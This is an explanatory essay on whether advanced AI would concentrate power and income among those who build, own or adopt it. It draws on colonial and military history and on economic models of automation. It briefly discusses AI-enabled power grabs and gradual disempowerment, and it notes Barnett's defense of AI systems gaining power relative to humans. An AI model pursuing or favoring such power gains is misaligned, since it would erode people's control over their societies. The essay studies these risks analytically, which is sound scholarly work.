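# Power concentration through AI and the position of those who do not build or adopt it

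## What is the argument that AI will leave non-adopters without influence?

Power concentration through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will shift wealth and control toward the people who build, own or adopt them, leaving everyone else with less say over how their society runs. Writers who worry about this expect AI to change the economy and the balance of power as much as industrialization did. Many have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for. They argue that if machines do this work, employers and governments will stop needing most people, who will then struggle to be heard.

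Losing influence would not necessarily make non-adopters worse off. Almost nobody has a say in the design of antibiotics or jet engines, and nearly everyone is better off for having them. Someone might likewise have no control over AI, or over the people who run it, and still live a long and comfortable life on what it produces. Showing that people would lose influence takes different evidence from showing that the loss would be bad for them, and a person can accept one claim and reject the other.

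### Power, influence and welfare

Power is the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs use nearly this wording in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. Political influence is a person's or group's share of power over collective decisions, such as what to tax or whether to go to war.

Some political influence is formal, such as a vote, a seat in parliament or the right to sue the government. The rest is leverage, and much of it is bargaining power, which people have because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent. The essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* gives examples: truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, police officers can stand back while a protest topples a government, and soldiers can mutiny.

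People can also keep formal influence, such as the vote, after they lose leverage. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the subject from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which elections continue but AI companies supply most of the government's revenue, and the government mostly caters to them. Pointing out that AI takes away nobody's vote therefore only partly answers the worry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also emphasizes leverage. In remarks quoted in journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026), he says that the democratic balance of power depends on ordinary people creating economic value.

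The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes welfare as what is ultimately good for someone, rather than useful for getting something else, and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain, so on their view influence matters only through its effects on how life feels. Desire theorists count getting what one wants, so they would count a say in politics as good for anyone who wants one. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them, and could include political influence among them.

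### Four positions toward the technology

A builder is an organization that develops the most advanced AI systems. An owner is a person or body with a claim on the income from AI systems, chips or robots. A user uses AI that others built and own. A non-adopter does not use AI, either by choice or for lack of access. Since only organizations are builders by this definition, the first row below shows whoever is closest to a builder among persons and states.

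| Position | Person | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | A founder who runs an AI company | Anthropic | The United States, which can tax and regulate the leading developers |
| Owner | A saver with shares in a chipmaker | Amazon, which rents out computing power | A state whose investment fund holds AI shares |
| User | A student who asks a chatbot for help | A law firm that pays for an AI model | South Africa, which has no leading developer of its own |
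| Non-adopter | A retiree who has never opened a chatbot | A workshop that keeps to hand tools | A country that shuts foreign AI out of its market |

The positions overlap. Google builds models, owns data centers and uses its own AI. The retiree in the last row may earn income from AI without using it, because her pension fund is heavily invested in AI shares, while the student uses AI every day but has no ownership stake in it.

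Ownership of AI hardware is already concentrated in a few firms. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures describe control and do not show who receives the income, since companies of this size have many shareholders.

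Most states cannot build frontier AI and can only use it or go without. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht counts 193 countries that have no leading AI developer to tax or regulate.

### Refusal, lack of access and replacement

Some people choose not to adopt a technology. The best-known case is the Amish, whom *Learning from the Amish* (Risse, 2023) describes as a community intensely concerned with keeping control over how technology shapes its future. When they refuse a device, they exercise influence, at least over their own community.

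Many people refuse to use AI, though usually for less principled reasons. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 51% said they did not use AI chatbots (Lee, 2026, *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*). Of these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Worries about privacy and accuracy kept many others away, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

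Lee's main point is that totals of non-users combine people who choose not to use AI with people who cannot. In a South Korean government survey, 55.5% of respondents did not use generative AI. About half of those non-users saw no need for it or had no interest, but roughly a quarter of the non-users aged 60 and over said they did not know how to use it.

Lack of access can also come from poverty or from someone else's decision. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts AI use among working-age people at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. IT-Online reported a worldwide figure of 17.8% from the same study, which would make non-adopters the large majority of humanity. Microsoft's figure for the United States, 31.3%, is well below what Pew's survey implies, so the estimates depend heavily on how use is counted. They also don't distinguish people who choose not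 to use AI from those who can't. The limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 is a clearer case of exclusion. According to Leicht, the initial list of approved organizations included no firm or government outside the United States.

Replacement is different again, because it can happen even to keen users of AI. Sun met software engineers who joke about replacing themselves with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and notes that employment has already fallen among young workers in software engineering and customer service. Learning to use AI may help such people keep a job for a while, but it will do little for them if the tool eventually needs no operator.

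Countries can be in the same position. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that poor countries have mainly become richer by using their cheap labor to industrialize. If automation makes that labor worth little, they lose this way of becoming richer, no matter how many of their citizens use chatbots.

### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

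1. AI gives a large economic, military or persuasive advantage.
2. The advantage goes mainly to those who build, own or adopt AI.
3. Political influence follows such an advantage.
4. So everyone else loses political influence.
5. A person's welfare depends on that influence.

Step 4 is the conclusion of steps 1 to 3. The claim that those left out are harmed requires both step 4 and step 5.

**Premise 1** is about the number of people that large projects need. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. A leader with large plans must therefore persuade many people to cooperate, and a workforce of AI systems would remove that need. There is some evidence that AI can do the work. OpenAI's GDPVal test consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI's head of evaluations told Sun that the company's models now beat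 human professionals more than 80% of the time. Success on set tasks does not show that AI could run an organization, let alone an army. The most extreme version of the premise is that the people who control the most advanced AI could take power over everyone else, which needs separate examination.

**Premise 2** is ambiguous because building, owning and adopting AI are different things. If the gains go to whoever adopts AI, those who refuse it or cannot get it lose, and wider access would solve most of the problem. If the gains go to owners, most users lose as well. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. 80,000 Hours allows for the opposite outcome, in which competition between developers keeps giving everyone better models and evens out differences in ability. Which outcome is more likely depends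 on whether AI would move income from workers to the owners of machines, and on how people and countries fare when they only use AI or refuse it.

**Premise 3** can hold in two ways. Those with the advantage can use it for lobbying, weapons or persuasion, and those without it can lose leverage because nobody needs them any longer. Stead and Hobbs call the second process "human redundancy". The history of groups that lacked a powerful technology their rivals had is relevant to the premise, as are theories of why governments listen to people who produce things.

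Leicht objects that the people who might end up as an underclass still have a lot of political power today, and that the American government could tax the AI companies, expropriate them or ban automation outright. Political influence would then shape who gets the advantage from AI, as well as being shaped by it. This seems right, but it depends on voters acting while they still have leverage, and Leicht himself thinks the protection mostly doesn't extend beyond the United States.

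**Step 4** follows almost automatically, because political influence is a share, so if builders and owners hold more of it, others hold less. The loss could be small, as in ordinary politics, or it could amount to disempowerment, a lasting loss of the ability to influence the decisions that shape one's society. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where a small group severely disempowers most people in a way that nobody can reverse. *Human empowerment in an AI society* includes cases where every actor, including the builders, loses control at once, like nations in an arms race that none of them wanted.

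The counter-question applies to **Premise 5**, because a group can lose power relative to others while everybody's life improves. Matthew Barnett made this point in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025): the industrial revolution ended the aristocracy's dominance, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. Barnett was defending a future in which AI systems themselves gain power relative to humans, but his example is about people losing power to other people, so it fits here at least as well. It applies less well to people without property, such as a call center worker with no savings. Aristocrats had estates to live on, and Barnett's own account of how humans would get by relies on their owning land, businesses or investments.

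80,000 Hours lists further reasons why politically powerless people might do well. AI could create so much wealth that most people live better than today's richest, if the powerful allow it, and rulers who can never lose power would have less reason to repress anyone. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons very convincing, mainly because unchecked rulers have committed many of history's worst atrocities and nothing would stop new ones from changing their minds about being generous.

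That reply treats influence as something people need to protect the other things they value. This claim can be tested by checking whether people with political power have lived better, and by asking whether the link would hold in a much richer world. A different defense of premise 5 holds that powerlessness is bad for people even when they are rich and safe. Income and health statistics cannot settle that claim, because it is about what a good life consists of.

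### How the debate developed

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) suggested that automation could undo the economic conditions that helped democracy spread. In December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued in an online essay that capital would matter more than ever after AGI. In 2025, he and Luke Drago published *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares states that rely on income from AI to states that rely on income from oil.

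*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, is distinctive in arguing that humans could lose influence step by step without anyone trying to seize power. A version appeared that year as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. 80,000 Hours later discussed this slow process alongside deliberate power grabs and treated the two as likely to reinforce each other.

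By 2026 the worry had a slogan, the "permanent underclass". Sun traces the word "underclass" to the 1960s, when Americans used it for factory workers left behind by postwar automation. The new slogan refers to the idea that people have a short time left to build wealth before machines can fully replace human labor, after which everyone stays in the class they are in. Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect this. She writes that most economic research does imply a milder claim, that mass automation would reduce workers' bargaining power and the labor share, the fraction of total income paid for work. Her account of the mood in Silicon Valley is based on conversations with insiders, who she says were gloomier in private than on the record.

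The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the slogan that even people at the bottom of a vastly richer world could be very well off. Leicht replied that Americans were worrying about the wrong people, because an American underclass could at least vote on what to do with the AI companies' profits, unlike the citizens of almost any other country.

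## Have groups that lacked a powerful technology lost influence before?

Groups that lacked a powerful technology have often lost influence, and some also lost their land and lives. Premise 3 of the argument holds that political influence follows a technological advantage. This is easiest to check with weapons, because a war quickly shows who can impose what on whom. But some groups that fell behind caught up within about twenty years, and the Amish have rejected much of modern technology for a century while keeping their farms and the protection of the courts.

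### Muskets in New Zealand

Māori tribes fought one another with wooden and stone hand weapons until European traders brought muskets. The first muskets gave their owners little advantage. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* recounts that around 1807, about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, marched against their rivals Ngāti Whātua with a handful of muskets. Ngāti Whātua, fighting with traditional weapons, ambushed and beat them. Early muskets were slow to reload, and many didn't fire at all. They were also expensive. Keane's *Musket wars* puts the price of one musket in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs.

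Ngāpuhi kept buying anyway, and by about 1818 they had enough guns to raid the Bay of Plenty successfully. In 1821 their chief Hongi Hika acquired 300 more, according to NZHistory, the history site of New Zealand's culture ministry. Over the next two years he defeated tribes around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua. Te Papa, the national museum, says the muskets were effective partly because of the fear they caused, and that Ngāpuhi attacked as far south as Cook Strait.

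The advantage was also self-reinforcing. Custom required men to cultivate the sweet potato, but slaves and women could grow the ordinary potato, which Europeans had introduced. A tribe that took captives could therefore send more men to war and trade the surplus potatoes for more muskets.

Keane thinks around 20,000 people died in the wars, directly or indirectly, and NZHistory puts the population at perhaps 100,000. Both figures are rough, but together they imply that about one person in five died. Ngāpuhi were better armed but also suffered heavy casualties. Survivors on the losing side often faced slavery or exile.

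The gap closed because every tribe started trading for guns. Tribes also rebuilt their pā, or fortified villages, with trenches and firing parapets, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden incoming shot. Ngāi Tahu in the South Island became much harder to fight once they had muskets, and in 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion. According to NZHistory, there were no more easy victories once all the tribes had guns. By that account, the decisive advantage lasted about fifteen years.

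A tribe that caught up in weapons by 1835 did not necessarily get its territory back, because the colonial Native Land Court later settled land ownership by the tribal boundaries of 1840, which the wars had just redrawn. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* adds that thousands of people had fled their land by then, which freed large areas for European settlers.

The historian Angela Ballara, whose work NZHistory summarizes, argues that the Musket Wars followed Māori custom, often settled old scores, and would have happened without guns, which only made them more destructive. This is a good objection to the claim that muskets caused the wars, but a much weaker one to the claim that muskets decided who lost them in the 1820s.

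Equal armament may not fully explain the peace either. Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) quotes the abstract of a theory that deadlier weapons have two opposite effects. They deter attacks, but they also make early death more likely, which gives people less reason to invest in their livelihoods. If such investment pays well, the deterrent effect is stronger and peace lasts, but in a poor economy deadlier weapons make the violence worse. New Zealand in the 1830s seems to fit the peaceful outcome, since fighting there gave way to economic rivalry. But European diseases and exhaustion also made peace more likely, so New Zealand is weak evidence for the theory.

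### China and Japan in the industrial age

China had invented gunpowder, but by 1839 its guns were out of date. That year the Chinese government seized and destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton, and Britain went to war over it. The British force included armed steamers, among them the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, which could tow sailing warships against the wind and enter shallow rivers. Many of the Chinese soldiers facing it carried matchlock muskets, which European armies had given up more than a century before. In 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and could then cut off the grain supply to Beijing.

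China signed the Treaty of Nanjing in August 1842. It ceded Hong Kong Island, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars, and it soon lost the freedom to set its own tariffs. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France forced it to legalize the opium trade. China remained a sovereign state, but it lost political influence because it could no longer decide its own policy on drugs or trade.

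Japan started from a similar position. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry steamed into Edo Bay and demanded that the country open up, and by 1858 Japan had accepted treaties that capped its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Its leaders knew what had happened to China. After a group of reformers took over the government in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, they abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription in 1873, and built railways, shipyards and modern factories. Japan defeated China in 1895, ended the foreigners' legal privileges in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

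China also tried to catch up. From the 1860s its officials built arsenals and bought warships, including two German-built battleships stronger than anything in the Japanese fleet of 1894, but China still lost the war with Japan that began that year. Buying the technology was evidently not enough without an army, a tax system and a government that could use it. The Chinese state had also been weakened by the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864. The contrast with Japan therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adopting industry.

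The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated countries' shares of world output in *The World Economy* (2001). Paul Bairoch estimated their shares of world manufacturing in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). All figures below are percentages, and the earliest are rough reconstructions.

| Country | Output, 1820 | Output, 1870 | Output, 1913 | Manufacturing, 1830 | Manufacturing, 1860 | Manufacturing, 1913 |
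|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33 | 17 | 9 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| United States | 2 | 9 | 19 | 2 | 7 | 32 |

Japan's share of world output hardly changed. Industrialization let it keep pace with a fast-growing world economy, and it owed its independence to how the state used that small share. China's share fell sharply, mainly because other economies grew. By Maddison's estimates, China produced slightly more in 1913 than in 1820, while world output roughly quadrupled. Its people were on average a little poorer by 1913.

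Wars generally favor the better-armed side, though less strongly than the Opium Wars suggest. Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, examined 103 wars between states, counting draws as half a win. Countries that attacked with more advanced weapons than their target won 89% of the time, compared with 50% for attackers with inferior weapons. Some of this gap reflects other strengths that tend to come with good weapons, and it shrank from 39 percentage points to 29 when Hariri and Wingender accounted for population, industry and military spending.

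Some people can also lose influence when their own country adopts a powerful technology. Japan as a state gained influence from industrial technology, but the samurai, the hereditary warriors who had dominated the country for centuries, lost their privileged position. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions that they were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. The government stopped their stipends and banned them from wearing swords in 1876, and the next year its conscript army crushed the largest samurai revolt, although the rebels also carried firearms.

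### Modern weapons and democracy

States have usually had better weapons than the people they govern, and a wider gap could make rulers harder to remove. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) tested whether such a gap has held back democracy. They recorded when 169 independent countries adopted each of 29 types of weapon between 1820 and 2010, including the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter. Each country's score is the number of types it has adopted.

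Weapons spread much faster than wealth. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* reports that the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, yet on average had as many of these weapon types as the rich countries had in the 1960s. According to JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, Hariri and Wingender's account of a follow-up paper, weapons in Western Europe improved while society was also becoming richer and more demanding, but rulers elsewhere often got modern weapons before there was much of a middle class to oppose them.

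Comparing well-armed and poorly armed autocracies directly would be misleading, because a secure dictator may be able to buy more weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrument, which is something that affects a country's chance of becoming democratic only by changing how well armed it is. They used the adoption of weapons by other countries, giving nearer countries more weight. If weapons spread partly by geography, some autocrats will have been better armed because of where their country lies, regardless of their own strength or plans.

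With this method, the yearly chance of a democratic transition was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the least armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. Over ten years, the gap is 14 points, by Scientia's figures. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, by Hariri and Wingender, also reports a simpler comparison, in which autocracies with above-median weapons were half as likely to democratize as the rest at a given level of income.

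The likely mechanism is that a small loyal force with modern weapons can disperse a large crowd, or keep it from forming. Hariri and Wingender's 2025 paper compares autocracies before and after the start of mass resistance. Resistance was associated with an increase of about 15 percentage points in the chance of democratization after one year where the regime's weapons were less advanced, but the association was small and statistically insignificant where they were more advanced. These newer figures are correlations, so the claim that weapons caused the difference depends on the instrumental variable in *Jumping the Gun*.

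The instrument has had one outside check. *A Comment on Jumping The Gun* (Sen, Maitra and Cameron, 2023) reran the analysis with old weapons counting for less, and then with one country, decade or region left out at a time. The main results held. Sen and colleagues were less sure about the instrument's key assumption, that neighbors' weapons are not tied to other things that affect democracy. Hariri and Wingender had found no significant link between their instrument and income, trade or war. But when Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument's values 1,000 times, chance alone rarely produced links as strong as the real ones, which suggests that the links are real. Limited computing power forced them to use a simplified version of this test. Countries near each other also share much besides weapons, including political ideas and foreign patrons, so some doubt about the size of the effect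 seems warranted.

The data also show only whether a state used a weapon, not how many it had, and they leave out surveillance technology. Most of the difference between well-armed and poorly armed autocracies arose before the Second World War and after 1989, so the pattern may have been different during the Cold War. Modern weapons also gave rulers no protection against military coups. Even a dictator who can ignore a crowd needs the loyalty of the people who operate the tanks and helicopters.

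### The Amish and the tolerance of the majority

The Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people in North America, accept some technologies and reject others. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* describes how they weigh each one, from roller skates to power tools, against the *Ordnung*, their rule of life, and how different communities reach different answers. The Amish own land, run businesses and sell to their neighbors, so they have stayed in the wider economy while rejecting many of its tools.

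American law has accommodated the Amish, though only after conflicts. Many Amish regard Social Security, the federal pension scheme, as insurance that replaces the duty to care for one another. In 1961 tax officials seized and sold three horses belonging to Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay the Social Security tax. The case embarrassed the government, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of sects that object to insurance, have existed since 1950 and look after their own dependents. Members who take the exemption give up their Social Security benefits.

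Schooling was the other main conflict. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but Amish parents wanted them to stop after eighth grade. A court fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of school. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom. The judges gave weight to the community's long record of supporting itself and obeying the law, and added that few other groups could make such a case.

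Gamma Interface, an essay by a human writer and an AI system, objects that the Amish survive only because a much stronger society lets them. On this view, the majority leaves them alone because they don't compete for anything it cares about. If so, the Amish are a poor model for living beside people with far more powerful AI, who might want the land or resources that non-adopters hold.

The objection implies that accommodation should end where it burdens others, and it largely did. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), an Amish employer sought an exemption from paying Social Security taxes for his workers. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, reasoning that the tax system could not function if every religious group could challenge it. But in 1988 Congress extended an existing exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers, which burdened outsiders little.

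The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are a harsher comparison. They followed Nunuku's Law, an ancestral ban on killing. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, people from the Māori tribes Ngāti Tama and Ngāti Mutunga arrived on a European ship in two voyages in November and December 1835. The Moriori outnumbered them almost two to one but kept to their law and did not fight back. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Moriori elders counted 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, many of them from introduced diseases, and only 101 Moriori remained in 1862.

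Solomon, a descendant of the survivors, writes in *Introduction* (2019) that the British Crown knew about the enslavement and did nothing, despite its obligation to protect the Moriori. The comparison with the Amish is imperfect, because the Moriori refused killing rather than technology, and isolation had kept them from European weapons until recently. But both were peaceful communities facing people who could overpower them, and their fates seem to have differed mainly because of differences in the stronger side. The newcomers to the Chathams wanted the land, and no court or army stopped them.

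So Amish security does depend on the restraint of others, but "indifference" is the wrong word for that restraint. Officials cared enough to seize Byler's horses, and outsiders, organized as the National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom, paid for the defense in *Yoder*. The Amish won that case under a constitutional right that other Americans also rely on, which makes it harder to take away than a favor. But this protection still requires a state that enforces its rules on behalf of people with little power.

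### Colonized peoples as a precedent

Carvalho's paper explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which AI concentrates the economy in a few hands and most people become poor and dispensable. He thinks the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, and that earlier waves of automation may be a poor guide. He thinks this partly because indigenous peoples lost the skills, beliefs and roles around which they had organized their lives, as well as territory.

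New Zealand offers some evidence that a group can adopt a powerful technology and still lose influence because it remains far behind in the resources needed to produce it. By the 1840s most Māori tribes had muskets and experience in using them. This had restored the balance of power between tribes, but it could not make up for the British Empire's larger population and industry. In the wars of 1845 to 1872, the government could field up to 18,000 troops against about 5,000 Māori fighters, and it confiscated some 16,000 square kilometers of Māori land.

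The comparison is weaker in other respects. Disease, which has no obvious counterpart in AI, did much of the damage. Keane notes that in the decades after the Musket Wars it affected the Māori population far more than the fighting had. Colonizers were also mostly strangers who wanted land, whereas Americans with no stake in AI can still outvote those who have one, as Leicht points out. The colonial precedent therefore seems more relevant to relations between countries than to relations within a rich democracy.

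### What the cases have in common

Rivalry was involved in nearly all the losses. Ngāpuhi wanted revenge for old grievances, Britain wanted Chinese trade on its own terms, and dictators wanted to stay in office. Rivalry also pushes people to adopt new technology. In Hariri and Wingender's 2025 data, a country adopted a new weapon about two and a half years sooner if it was at war in the first decade after the weapon's invention, and about three years sooner if a neighbor had adopted it in that time. These estimates come from comparing each country with itself, so lasting differences in wealth don't explain them.

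How long an advantage lasts seems to depend heavily on price. After Prussia's victories of 1864 and 1866, the breech-loading rifle spread so quickly that only a few states lacked it by 1870. Tanks and jet fighters cost much more, and some states still had none fifty years after their introduction. Muskets eventually became cheap enough for every Māori tribe, while protesters have no realistic way to obtain helicopters. This gives some support to the argument that wide diffusion matters more than invention. But if the strongest AI systems stay expensive to run, the advantage they give may last longer.

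Where the weaker group could not catch up, its fate depended on what restrained the stronger one. A constitution restrained Wisconsin, but nothing comparable restrained the invaders of the Chatham Islands, or the foreign powers in Japan's ports until Japan had rebuilt its state.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that the cases were easy to choose because their outcomes are well known. People often write histories of conquest, but seldom of groups that went without a technology and lost little. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and gave up all weapons except its police force's small arms, and it has remained an independent democracy. Hariri and Wingender note that other small states have skipped expensive weapons and relied on allies or remoteness instead. Weapons are also the technology most likely to turn an advantage into domination, so examples from war will overstate the effect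 of one group merely having better factories or software.

*Jumping the Gun* is the only evidence here that largely avoids this problem, because Hariri and Wingender started with every independent state and then looked at what happened. Even their data omit peoples who had already lost their independence. They found a real but gradual effect, a reduction of 1.3 percentage points a year in the chance of democracy, rather than the sudden ruin of the best-known cases.

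## Would AI move income from workers to the owners of machines?

AI that could do nearly all paid work would probably move income from workers to the people who own machines. The standard economic models of automation predict this, although in the simplest of them wages also rise. The size of the shift is less clear because it depends on what people would want to buy once machines could make almost anything.

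### The labor share and the elasticity of substitution

Workers receive the labor share of income, and the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies receive the capital share. Which share grows as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can replace workers in production. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, they substitute easily and the elasticity is 2, whereas if they use only 5% more, it is 0.5.

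Economists often describe production with the constant-elasticity (CES) function:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here Y is output, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, σ is the elasticity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If competition gives owners and workers what an extra unit of capital or labor adds to output, the two shares have this ratio:

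$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labor share}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Suppose capital starts with one-third of income, so the ratio of capital's income to labor's is 1 to 2. The capital stock then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 1 to 200. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½ and the ratio rises to 5 to 1. The table shows the effect on everyone's income.

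| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Output | Wage per worker | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high | 98% lower |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high | 40 times as high |

If the number of machines grows a hundredfold and the elasticity is 0.5, there are too few people to run them, and each machine earns so little that owners' total income collapses. With an elasticity of 2, the same growth cuts the labor share from 67% to 17%, yet wages quadruple. The labor share can therefore fall while workers get much richer, so it is better evidence about who will have economic weight than about who will be poor.

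Wages could also fall. The example adds more machines of the same kind, whereas AI changes what machines can do. Once a machine can do a job as well as a person, employers have little reason to pay the person more than the machine costs, and that cost may keep dropping.

### Piketty's theory and full automation

In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt this. The rich save more of their income, he wrote, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better money managers and reach more kinds of investment. This concentration of wealth raises income inequality without limit only if capital's share of income holds up as capital accumulates, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

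In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, whose guests are often AI researchers, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

They argue that labor has always been a bottleneck in the past. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, returns fall and wages rise, and the process corrects itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, drawn from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They also note that the capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%, and that inventors have mostly tried to save labor, as one would expect if labor is scarce. Finally, they argue that if capital had been able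 to grow without more workers, every improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries.

Piketty's evidence on the other side comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labor complement each other, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarce, but it fell. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses after accounting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing. One unusual episode in two countries seems weak support for a general law, given how many other estimates contradict it.

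Under full automation, machines could do every task that production needs, so human labor would no longer be a bottleneck. Robots could build and run more robots, and an additional robot would stay useful however few people there were. By this reasoning, capital's share of income would rise toward 100%.

The economy is still far from this point. Trammell told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that in one sense no product is completely automated today, because people work somewhere in every supply chain. In the American computer and electronics industry, one of the most automated, owners of capital receive only about half of the value across the whole chain. The essay does not forecast when full automation will come, but it cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 25% chance that machines could fully automate all human work by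 2058, and a 50% chance that they could by just after 2100. The survey was done in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, so these dates may well be too late.

### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would resemble the distribution of ownership, which is much more unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and estimate well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these stocks, and the bottom half own 1%.

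| Country or asset | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| United States, income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| South Africa, income in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| United States, wealth | 0.75 |
| United States, publicly traded stocks | over 0.9 |

Stock ownership matters because different kinds of capital would not gain equally from automation. About half of what the poorest half of Americans own is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, and the very rich will not compete to buy it. Trammell and Patel expect most of the gains to go to companies, which poorer households hardly own. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

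Wealth statistics usually leave out Social Security, which is worth a lot to poorer retirees. Counting it would make wealth look more equal, but Social Security wouldn't help retirees much under full automation, because its funding comes mainly from a tax on wages.

If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. Trammell and Patel think it would keep growing instead, because some people save more than others and the rich tend to earn higher returns. If two equal fortunes grow at 7% and 5% a year, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after 50 years. In the past, rising wages and falling returns worked against this divergence, but under full automation they no longer would.

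Private markets are one reason for the unequal returns. Young companies often grow a lot before they sell shares to the public, so only founders, early employees and large investors profit from that growth. Ordinary Americans can't put their retirement savings directly into a private AI company, but a sovereign ruler can invest in one. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel link this rise to the growing value of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to assess and which a company may have to reveal to sell shares widely. They acknowledge that AI could reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool small savings.

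Inheritance would also matter more. Today someone born poor can become rich by working or starting a company, and new fortunes regularly displace old ones. Once AI systems do the work and run the companies, a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend almost entirely on how much their parents own and pass on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so families would have a strong reason to use trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly.

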